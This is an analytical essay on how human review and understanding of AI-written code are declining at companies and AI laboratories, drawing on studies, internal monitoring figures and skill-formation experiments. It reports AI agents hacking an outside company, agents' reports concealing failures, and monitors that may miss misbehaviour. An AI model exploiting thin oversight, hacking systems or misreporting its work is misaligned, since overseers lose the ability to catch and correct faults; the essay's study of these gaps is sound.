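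- The study detects AI mainly from traces that tools leave in the record, such as a line naming the tool as co-author. It found them in about 17% of pull requests by the end, which is a minimum, since some tools leave no trace and some ways of merging code erase it.
- The gap in review rates between AI and other changes disappears when projects count according to their number of regular contributors instead of their number of changes. A few busy projects that merge many AI changes without review may therefore account for most of the gap.
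- Fewer comments may mean better code. An author who has already had an AI tool find the obvious mistakes leaves less for a colleague to point out.

Changes also got longer, which lowers the number of comments per line even if reviewers write as many comments on each change. The average reviewed change had about 370 lines in early 2024. By June 2026, the average was about 600 lines for changes without detected AI use and 770 for changes with it. Comments per reviewed change fell by about a quarter in both groups, from about 1.45 to 1.1, which was much less than the fall in comments per line. Some of the extra lines may be in program-generated files that nobody normally reads, because the study does not exclude them.

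The missing reviews are also hard to interpret. A developer who asks an agent for a change may read all of it before submitting it under their own name, but the study counts only reviews by other people. On the other hand, a formal review may consist of one click. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), an earlier study of agents on GitHub, found that half of the accepted pull requests from OpenAI's Codex closed within 18 minutes, compared with 3.9 hours for those written by people. Eighteen minutes may be enough for a small fix that the reviewer had just requested, but it leaves little time for a second person to find the change, understand it and think about what it might break.

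### Much more code, slightly more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) find in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that finished software has increased noticeably more slowly than code. If human review had simply given way everywhere, the two should have increased at almost the same rate. The researchers studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public activity and Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They matched each new AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, rather than with a current non-user, because many apparent non-users were using AI privately.

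Adopting AI autocomplete raised the number of commits, the small bundles of changes that developers record as they work, by about 40%. The total increase was about 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work on their own. The effect shrank at later stages. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases, or packaged versions of the software, rose by only 30%.

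Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage of production combines what comes from the previous stage with further human effort, and the gain depends on how easily one can replace the other. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human work. For a single stage that gives equal weight to both, the relationship would be

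Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the code coming in, H is human effort and Y is finished output, all starting at 1. If X rises to 2.5 and H stays at 1, Y rises only to about 1.23. Even an unlimited supply of code could not raise it above 1.26. The equal weights are only for illustration, but any weights would produce a ceiling.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that oversight becomes nominal. If people still determine how much software comes out, they have some practical influence over it. But the slow stage may not be review. People also have to choose what to build, test it with customers and decide when it is ready. Or a team may release once a month out of habit, in which case each release now contains more code and the number of releases doesn't reflect the increase. The team could keep to that schedule even if nobody read most of the code.

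Demand may also be part of the explanation. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications across four large marketplaces but no increase in total use of new applications in the three months after launch. The new software may be poor, or users may need more time to find it; the data don't show which. Either way, a lack of users limits the harm from unreviewed code without any work by reviewers. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, which would include much of the code written under a mandate like the one above.

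### Whether review slows output or gives way

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that when organisations combine AI authors with human reviewers, review will hold up delivery, and the growing queue will put reviewers under so much time pressure that their work becomes a formality. It recommends that an independent agent review AI-written code, and that people step in only when an agent is uncertain or a change exceeds a set level of risk, an approach known as management by exception.

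The company that He and colleagues studied went through much of this sequence. Its review queue grew, and then it let more work bypass human reviewers. Demirer's model helps explain why. In the example above, 2.5 times as much code raised output by only 23% when human effort stayed fixed. If the company also halved the human effort that each change required, H would in effect double and output would reach about 2.2 times its starting level. Hiring enough people to double H would have the same effect, but hiring is slow and expensive. A company gains more from reducing human review when that review limits production more tightly.

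A bottleneck therefore does not show that oversight is secure. The 30% rise in releases reflects how developers worked during the study, and it could grow quickly if more organisations let automated approval replace human approval. It could also stay small if product decisions or a shortage of users, rather than review, limit releases. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart from total releases alone. They would also need to know how long changes waited for review, how many skipped it and what happened to those that did.

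The public repositories suggest that review need not weaken as the volume of code grows. The established projects in Bodkin's data handled about 50% more changes a month without a fall in the share that people formally reviewed. The company had to handle three times as many changes and had promised to double a measure that rewarded merging. Both differences probably mattered. A maintainer of a public project can leave a contribution waiting for weeks without missing a target, but an engineer at the company who did the same would have held back the measure that management was tracking.

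At the end of the study, human oversight of code at the company had weakened but not disappeared. People still reviewed about two-thirds of the changes and commented on about a fifth. For the third that people did not review, the company relied on automated review and on faults becoming visible later. The company's target did not measure how much of the merged code people had read. He et al. recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and track the code that people no longer examine.

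## AI laboratories whose models write most of their code

AI laboratories have handed more of their work to AI than the customer-support company had, and they use their models to build later models. A hidden fault in training code can therefore carry over into the next model. Bodkin and colleagues note that such a fault may be impossible to detect, and that fixing it is costly because the laboratory has to train the model again.

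The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published similar ones. Both companies chose what to measure and what to release.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. The rest of the code merged in May includes some generated by conventional programs, so people wrote less than a fifth of the total.

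In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. It also says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, so a target like the customer-support company's is unlikely to explain the increase.

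Engineers now often supply a goal and leave the method to Claude. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. The engineer could check the result without following every step, by seeing whether the crashes stopped.

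Larger batches of work are harder to check. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to write them. If reading each fix took half an hour, checking them all would take at least 400 hours, or ten working weeks. The fall in errors is good evidence that the fixes worked, but it is little evidence about whether any of them damaged something else.

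Anthropic warns that if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, human review will become the bottleneck in AI development. Elsewhere in the same report, it says that this has already begun. It explains the problem with *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If a part that took a share p of the original time becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes

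1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose a change takes ten hours of staff time: six for writing, two for review and two for everything else. If writing becomes ten times as fast, the total falls to 4.6 hours, and the process is about 2.2 times as fast. Review grows from 20% of the time to 43%. Even instant writing would make the process only 2.5 times as fast.

In this hypothetical example, staff would have to spend no more than 1.25 hours on each change to produce eight times as many in the same total hours. That is less than the two hours that review alone used to take. Some of Anthropic's extra code may be easy to read, but an eightfold increase is hard to explain unless people now spend much less time writing and reviewing each line. An automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before it merges, which may help people spend less time on each line.

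### What a person does when Claude "leads"

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports a broader set of figures on how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs, how the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power.

The research measure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says that AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the measured work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached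 AL5.

Bodkin and colleagues quote a definition of the "leads" level in which the human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". They point out that none of this requires the person to understand the output. Suppose Claude changes how a model is trained and the model's test score rises by two points. The supervisor can approve the change because the score rose, without knowing why it rose or whether the change made the model worse at something the test doesn't cover. The supervisor can also correct course without understanding the work, by telling an agent to try again until the score improves.

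Bodkin and colleagues conclude that approval without comprehension is meaningless. They apply this to a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A laboratory could meet the wording of that rule by having someone click to approve each change. "Meaningless" is slightly too strong, because a supervisor who doesn't understand a change can still refuse it when the result is visibly bad, but can't catch faults that leave the visible result looking good.

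The 26% figure doesn't show how often this happens, because the scale records only who does the work. A supervisor at AL4 may study the output more carefully than one at AL3. The rise from 1% to 26% does show that people do less of the work themselves, which gives them fewer chances to learn how it works.

### Thirty thousand agents and fifty cases a week

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Mint reports that every action they take first passes through an automated monitor, usually within seconds. The monitor checked more than a billion decisions that month, or about 370 a second. For people to spend ten seconds on each decision, about 3,700 reviewers would have had to be working at any given moment, day and night.

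The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in the month. Another system later checks the agents' records for problems that build up gradually or involve several agents. It flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people.

Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) adds that this later check flags one or two cases per thousand. If that rate and the weekly total refer to the same kind of record, the system checks 50 to 100 million records a week, and people see about one in every 1 to 2 million.

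With fifty cases a week, one full-time reviewer could spend about 48 minutes on each, so people may well have effective oversight of the cases that reach them. They depend on the monitors to detect faults in everything else, and the online monitor also determines which actions to stop.

According to Infobae, the company measures its monitoring by coverage (how much activity the monitors cover), latency (how quickly they act) and escalation rate (how often they pass a case on). None of these shows how many harmful actions the monitors miss. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely misbehave, as Anthropic believes, or that the monitor often fails to recognise misbehaviour. Planted faults, which Reid and colleagues propose for testing human reviewers, could also distinguish between these two explanations. Bodkin and colleagues describe one such proposal, *oversight red-teaming*,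 in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage the company's research and checks whether its everyday oversight catches the sabotage.

### Management by exception

In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a guide, "Steps of AI Adoption". As Bodkin and colleagues summarise it, development at step 3 is automated, and people manage by exception, looking only at flagged work. The safeguards are automatic reviews and control over what goes into the agents. At step 4, Claude starts most of the hundreds or thousands of agents, while people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny wrote that Anthropic was on step 3 and "pushing toward 4". Neither step requires anyone to write documentation that a person could follow, or to check that anyone understands the work.

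Management by exception makes sense when most work is routine and serious faults are easy to recognise. A power station doesn't need someone to read every temperature measurement if an alarm reliably sounds at the dangerous ones. Management by exception works less well when nobody knows in advance what a serious fault looks like, which is common in research. It also assumes that the person who answers the alarm can work out what went wrong without having followed the work until then.

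Some staff say they can't always understand faults when they occur. One Anthropic employee, quoted in the company's June report, described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why", and added, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Such faults are easy to notice, but staff need to understand them before correcting them. Another employee had not written any code for about five months.

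OpenAI researchers have described something similar. Daniel Selsam wrote in a personal statement on AI risk that researchers were losing "the ability and the will to take true ownership" of work done by models. He added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." The pseudonymous OpenAI researcher roon wrote that staff had "no choice but to ask another astra" to read what one copy of the company's Astra model had produced. Roon said people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

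These remarks come from a few people and don't show how common the experience is. Selsam was writing to warn about AI risk, and Anthropic selected the quotations in its own report. Still, all of these people work inside the laboratories, and their accounts fit the company figures, because a person who reads little code could merge eight times as much of it far more easily than one who reads every line.

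### Better work or less looking

Anthropic says that over the past year its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude mid-task less and less often, even on the most difficult and open-ended tasks. As evidence, it reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on open-ended tasks in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. A session counts as a success if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing correction.

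People may intervene less often because the AI makes fewer faults or because they notice fewer of them. If a share f of tasks contains a fault and people catch a share d of those faults, they intervene in f × d of tasks and miss faults in f × (1 − d). The table starts from an invented case in which people intervene in 40% of tasks, and shows three ways the intervention rate could fall to 10%.

| | Tasks with a fault | Faults that people catch | Tasks with an intervention | Tasks with a missed fault |
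|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| AI works better | 12.5% | 80% | 10% | 2.5% |
| People look less | 50% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Some of both | 25% | 40% | 10% | 15% |

A manager who sees only the intervention rate can't tell these outcomes apart. In the mixed case, the AI makes half as many mistakes as before, but more of them go uncorrected.

There is good evidence that Claude's work has improved. Anthropic asks each model it releases to make a small AI training program run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. This result doesn't depend on how closely anyone watched the model. However, Anthropic warns that these gains don't translate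 into an equal speed-up of real training. AI is also easiest to trust on tasks like this one, which have a fixed goal and automatic checks.

The session success rate is weaker evidence because another copy of Claude judges the sessions. The judge and the agent may share blind spots, and if a user overlooks a mistake, the judge has no correction to count. The staff testimony and the growth in code suggest that people are also checking less. Both changes have probably happened, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

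OpenAI also tracks interventions. "Research acceleration", which it published in September 2026, covers success rates and required interventions for tasks of different estimated lengths, according to Bodkin and colleagues. The breakdown by length helps show whether any fall in the overall intervention rate is due to staff handing over more short, easy tasks.

Bodkin and colleagues call the intervention rate the closest available proxy for human understanding, but add that it doesn't distinguish people who understand the code from people who respond only to bad output or a failure. For example, a researcher may paste an error message back to the agent and ask for another attempt. This intervention helps, but it requires no knowledge of the code. Neither company has proposed a level for these figures at which it would limit its use of AI.

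Studying faults that someone eventually found would be more informative. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal to record how serious each fault was, how long it went undiscovered, and how much human and automated review the work had received. If serious faults took longer to surface as interventions fell, people were probably checking less. However, this evidence arrives late and excludes faults that nobody ever finds.

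### Whether research has doubled in speed

In August 2026, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. The company's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Until recently, critics could say that all this activity had not made AI research as a whole much faster.

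METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, provided outside evidence in November. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's commentary on the results, quotes the conclusions at length. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

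This makes the objection that no doubling had occurred largely out of date, though one year of faster progress doesn't show that the pace will last. The estimate relies heavily on benchmark scores, which rose at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, so progress in deciding what to research or in making models safe could be slower.

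Staff estimates are much higher and much less reliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing four times as much as they would without AI, an estimate Anthropic thought somewhat high. By the time of METR's assessment, users of the most capable internal model reported being 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

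Even an accurate productivity figure wouldn't directly show how much faster research goes, because experiments also take time and computing power. Anthropic argued that doubling overall progress would require a gain roughly ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that people working about five times as fast would be enough. The disagreement matters for oversight because a company that expects progress to double only after a much larger gain has less reason to prepare for it now.

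If a year's worth of progress arrives in six months, staff have half as long to find out how one model fails before a much more capable one replaces it. Human review may still be slowing the company down, but the figures for overall progress can't show whether it would have moved even faster without review.

Outsiders also have little to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up would show others how to go faster. That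 concern is reasonable, but readers have to take the assessment's conclusion largely on trust.

The same access let METR question a decision Anthropic had made about itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Magma scenario and now works at METR, went further, saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. A threshold can prompt people to act only if they recognise when they have reached it, and here informed people disagreed about whether they had.

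### People still choose the goals

The Indian Express writes in its account of METR's findings that human researchers remain in control of the process and that most of the acceleration comes from AI that assists them. McCandlish reads METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. People at the laboratories can also still stop work, as when OpenAI paused some training after its agents hacked the company Hugging Face.

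Anthropic says the main advantage people still have in research is judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. In one experiment, its researchers took 129 moments when a person had steered a research session in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models what they would have done. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, acted as judge. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the person's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in another 127 cases, where the person had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

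Choosing a goal gives a person real influence over where research goes, but much less ability to notice faults in the work. Anthropic's most ambitious experiment shows the difference. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the result with the weak supervisor alone and the result when the strong model learned from correct answers. If those results were 60% and 80%, for example, a method that reached 70% would have closed half the gap.

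Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000. People chose the problem and decided how to score it, and the agents designed every experiment.

The method didn't transfer cleanly to the much larger models that Anthropic uses in its products. A supervisor who had looked only at the score would have approved it as an almost complete success. Finding the limitation required a further test outside the agents' assigned task. People can keep running such tests for important projects, but Anthropic says its staff already have far more new ideas and tools than they can pursue. Testing each result properly leaves less time for choosing the next goal.

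## Developers who supervise coding agents

Software developers were the first to use agents on a large scale, so they offer the best evidence on how closely individuals follow an agent's work and how much of it they understand. Totals of merged code and completed reviews don't measure either of these.

Before a coding agent runs a command or makes an edit, it often shows the proposed action to the developer, who approves or refuses it. Anthropic's Claude Code requires approval before each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval.

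### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

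Anthropic thinks users change how they oversee Claude as they gain experience. Beginners check each action before it happens, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Someone who has learned where Claude tends to fail might well oversee it better this way than by approving every step.

The same figures could also reflect weaker oversight. Beginners can refuse an action at the prompt, but users who have turned the prompts off can only interrupt. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore replace refusals, and experienced users may reject actions less often overall. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching faults. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt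 to correct Claude or give it context in only about three turns in 100. The technology news site The Decoder concluded from the study that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

Experienced users may also differ from beginners in other ways. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. People who use agents this heavily may have trusted them more from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

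Like the laboratories' intervention rates, the interruption rate doesn't show how many faults went unnoticed. An interruption may also come after the damage, whereas refusing a request prevents the action. In most programming this is a small problem, because developers can restore an earlier version of the code. Anthropic sampled nearly a million agent actions from outside customers' software and estimates that 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

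In the same sample, people appeared to have some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, and Anthropic considers these figures upper bounds. In Claude Code, Claude partly compensates by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions let the user make a decision, but they don't help when Claude is confident and wrong.

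### Why people stop reading the prompts

People who must approve one request after another tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues discuss this *approval fatigue* in arguing more broadly that using agents weakens the abilities needed to oversee them. They note that the user of an agent has to get the task done while also judging whether each step is safe.

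Suppose an agent makes 200 requests for approval a day, and one request a month is harmful. Over 20 working days, a developer who approves everything will be right 3,999 times out of 4,000. Spending ten seconds on each request would take about 11 hours a month to find one bad action. That is a good use of time if the action would delete a customer database, but not if it would break a throwaway prototype. The prompts look much the same in both cases, and after months of almost entirely harmless requests, the developer gets into the habit of approving them.

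Even a developer who reads every request may misjudge it because of automation bias or *anchoring*, which makes people more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. For example, if an agent proposes to fix a slow web page by storing more data in memory, the developer may check whether that would work but not whether a badly written database query caused the problem. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people write down their own view before they see the agent's. This also leaves a record of how often the two disagree, but it takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

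Developers often cannot keep up with a coding agent's records, which are long and accumulate quickly. These include its written reasoning, the tools it chose, the instructions it gave them and its exchanges with other agents. Some of these records change or disappear. They can also mislead, because an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and its reports may conceal failures.

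Poor approvals could also affect later models if a company trains on them. As in Cotra's scenario, training would reward whatever looks good to the user, and a tired user is easier to satisfy. Later agents may then produce more confident summaries and simpler plans, which users can more easily approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as possible but don't measure whether it has happened.

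The position paper relies heavily on research into older kinds of automation and on short studies of generative AI. It makes a good case that approval prompts are weak protection, but its stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer", needs evidence about how the same people change over time.

Mitchell and colleagues agree with Anthropic that requiring a person to approve every action is a poor rule. Anthropic, which sells these agents, would let users choose how to supervise as long as they can monitor and intervene. Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to do more to keep people able to do this. They propose grouping related actions so a person can judge them together, scheduling breaks and rotations, and assigning oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from approval.

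### How developers check an agent's work

Interviews with developers show little sign that experienced users have moved from approving agents' actions to watching them work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents in their jobs, most of them several times a week or daily. Participants rarely monitored an agent in real time, and most never actively looked at its reasoning. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One participant said that redirecting an agent partway through didn't get it back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

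These developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it and divided large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. A count of approvals or interruptions would not include any of this work, but it gives people real influence over the result. Smaller changes also make faults easier to find.

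Most of the remaining oversight came after the agent had finished. Some developers were very thorough, but many relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. Checking a plan is much quicker than reading code, but the agent may not have followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and the agent may have written them.
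- They skimmed the code, the explanations and the summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having too much to check, rather than laziness. They are often sensible. A developer who runs a hundred good tests without reading any code may well miss fewer errors than one who reads a hundred lines and runs no tests. But the shortcuts tend to fail together on an unfamiliar problem, where the developer can judge neither the plan nor the tests.

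Participants also found it hard to understand code they hadn't written. One had to spend "quite a bit of time" working out the code before making a very small change, such as a different font size. When an agent revised its work, reviewers felt they had to reread everything, because the agent might have changed other parts too.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The participants mostly gave agents small tasks, which made it reasonable to skip live monitoring. Developers who leave an agent running for an hour may watch it more closely or do something else.

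A later survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), found similar effects on understanding when developers compared their work with and without AI. With AI, they said they lost track more often of what their code was supposed to do, had less control over its design, and made much less use of a debugger, a tool for following a program step by step. Yet they reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as without AI. They may have relied on the AI to trace bugs while remaining responsible for getting them fixed. These are self-reports, so they don't show how much the developers' understanding changed.

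### Losing the practice that supervision needs

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more a system can do, the less its operator practises the task and the less they know about the system's current state. When the system fails, the operator must take over with weaker skills and little idea of what has been happening. The failures that most need a person are also likely to be rare or unusual.

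If an agent takes over 95 of the 100 bugs a developer used to fix each year, the developer gets a twentieth of the practice, and the five remaining bugs are probably the hardest. Fixing the 95 easier ones was also how the developer learned where the program was fragile. A better agent that fixes 99 leaves the developer with one bug a year, likely harder still. The company is much better off on most days, but it has fewer people who can fix the bugs the agent can't.

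This mainly affects the understanding that the power to correct requires. A developer can notice a crash without special skill, and can often stop the program and go back to the previous version. Working out why it crashed takes knowledge that comes largely from having done the work. Bainbridge's argument also suggests that a company can't keep an effective supervisor in reserve just by keeping someone on the payroll.

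### Experiments on learning and understanding

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether developers learn less when AI helps them with unfamiliar work. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python at least weekly but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request, and the rest worked without it. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

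The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a supervisor needs when an agent's code fails. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was not statistically significant. In its own account of the experiment, Anthropic suggests that the group without AI learned from running into more errors and having to resolve them.

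The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix the errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
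| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people who asked AI for explanations or about concepts averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The 12 who relied on it to write or debug code averaged about 33%. This suggests that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it. But participants chose their own approach, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. The groups are also very small, and the 86% comes from only two people.

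Shen and Tamkin measured how well people learned a new library. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to oversight, whether people understand the program they have just made. They had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited the code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Participants didn't know they would later be asked about their own code.

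The agent users produced more accurate programs in less time but understood them much less. When everyone then had to add features without the agent, the agent users started with better code but gained little advantage from it because they knew less about how it worked.

Students who let the agent's edits through automatically averaged about 62% on the comprehension questions, compared with 78% for those who approved each file separately. The groups had only six and seven students, respectively, and the second group had also scored higher on a test of prior knowledge. Its average was still lower than that of the students who had written their code with the chatbot's help. A developer who carefully reviews every change may still understand a program less well than one who wrote it.

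The loss of understanding is hard to see in the finished work. Among the agent users in Balepur's experiment, novices submitted programs as accurate as those of more skilled students but understood their programs less. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people also did better with AI than they later did without it. Those who had asked for AI help later solved about 3.4 items a minute alone, compared with 3.9 for those who had not. The people who asked for help may have been weaker at the puzzles anyway. Still, a manager who judged people in either experiment by their AI-assisted work would overestimate what they could do alone.

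### Experienced professionals

These experiments tested juniors and students, who still have much to learn, so the results provide little evidence about people who already have a skill. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues followed expert endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera) in Poland. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths.

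In 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced endoscopists, the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That would mean 60 fewer patients with an adenoma found per 1,000 examinations (95% confidence interval 16 to 105).

A fall of this size matters to patients, and it appeared after only a few months. However, nobody randomly assigned doctors or patients to the two periods, so the patients examined without AI may have differed after the system arrived, or the season may have made a difference. The fall remained after statistical adjustment for factors such as patients' age and sex, but adjustment can't remove unrecorded differences. The study also involved only one AI system, as The Decoder points out. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher, the researchers concluded only that continuous exposure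 to AI "might reduce" detection in unassisted examinations.

Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may still be able to recognise an adenoma. They may have got used to waiting for the system to flag growths, and looked less actively without it. A lapse of attention may be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, though it does as much harm while it lasts. Programming also differs from endoscopy because a developer can run code repeatedly and return to it the next day, while an endoscopist has to spot a growth during the examination.

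### When people keep checking and learning

People check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. In a 1998 flight-simulator study, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that professional pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors. Pilots who feel accountable may simply be more careful people, so the study doesn't prove that an employer can get the same effect by announcing that someone is responsible.

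One developer in the Microsoft interviews said they read and approved every line of the agent's code because colleagues made decisions in meetings that relied on them "knowing exactly how this code works". The prospect of being questioned gave the developer a reason to understand the code. Reviewers have much less reason to understand what they approve if nobody ever asks them about it. Accountability also doesn't give reviewers more time. Those with twice as many changes to read, like the reviewers at the customer-support company, may feel fully responsible and still have to skim.

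Some uses of AI improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had access to AI while studying scored higher on a later test taken without it, and a smaller gain remained after a week. AI access made students more likely to break the rules on the first test, so part of the gain on that test may not reflect learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that the gains were concentrated among students who used AI to explain concepts, while students who used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access.

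The review describes the same pattern in a set of trials with 1,222 participants. AI help improved their immediate performance but made them worse when they later worked alone, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In these trials, too, people chose how to use the AI. These trials and the Trio experiment fairly consistently link asking for explanations with better learning, but showing that the explanations cause it would require an experiment that assigns people to different ways of using AI.

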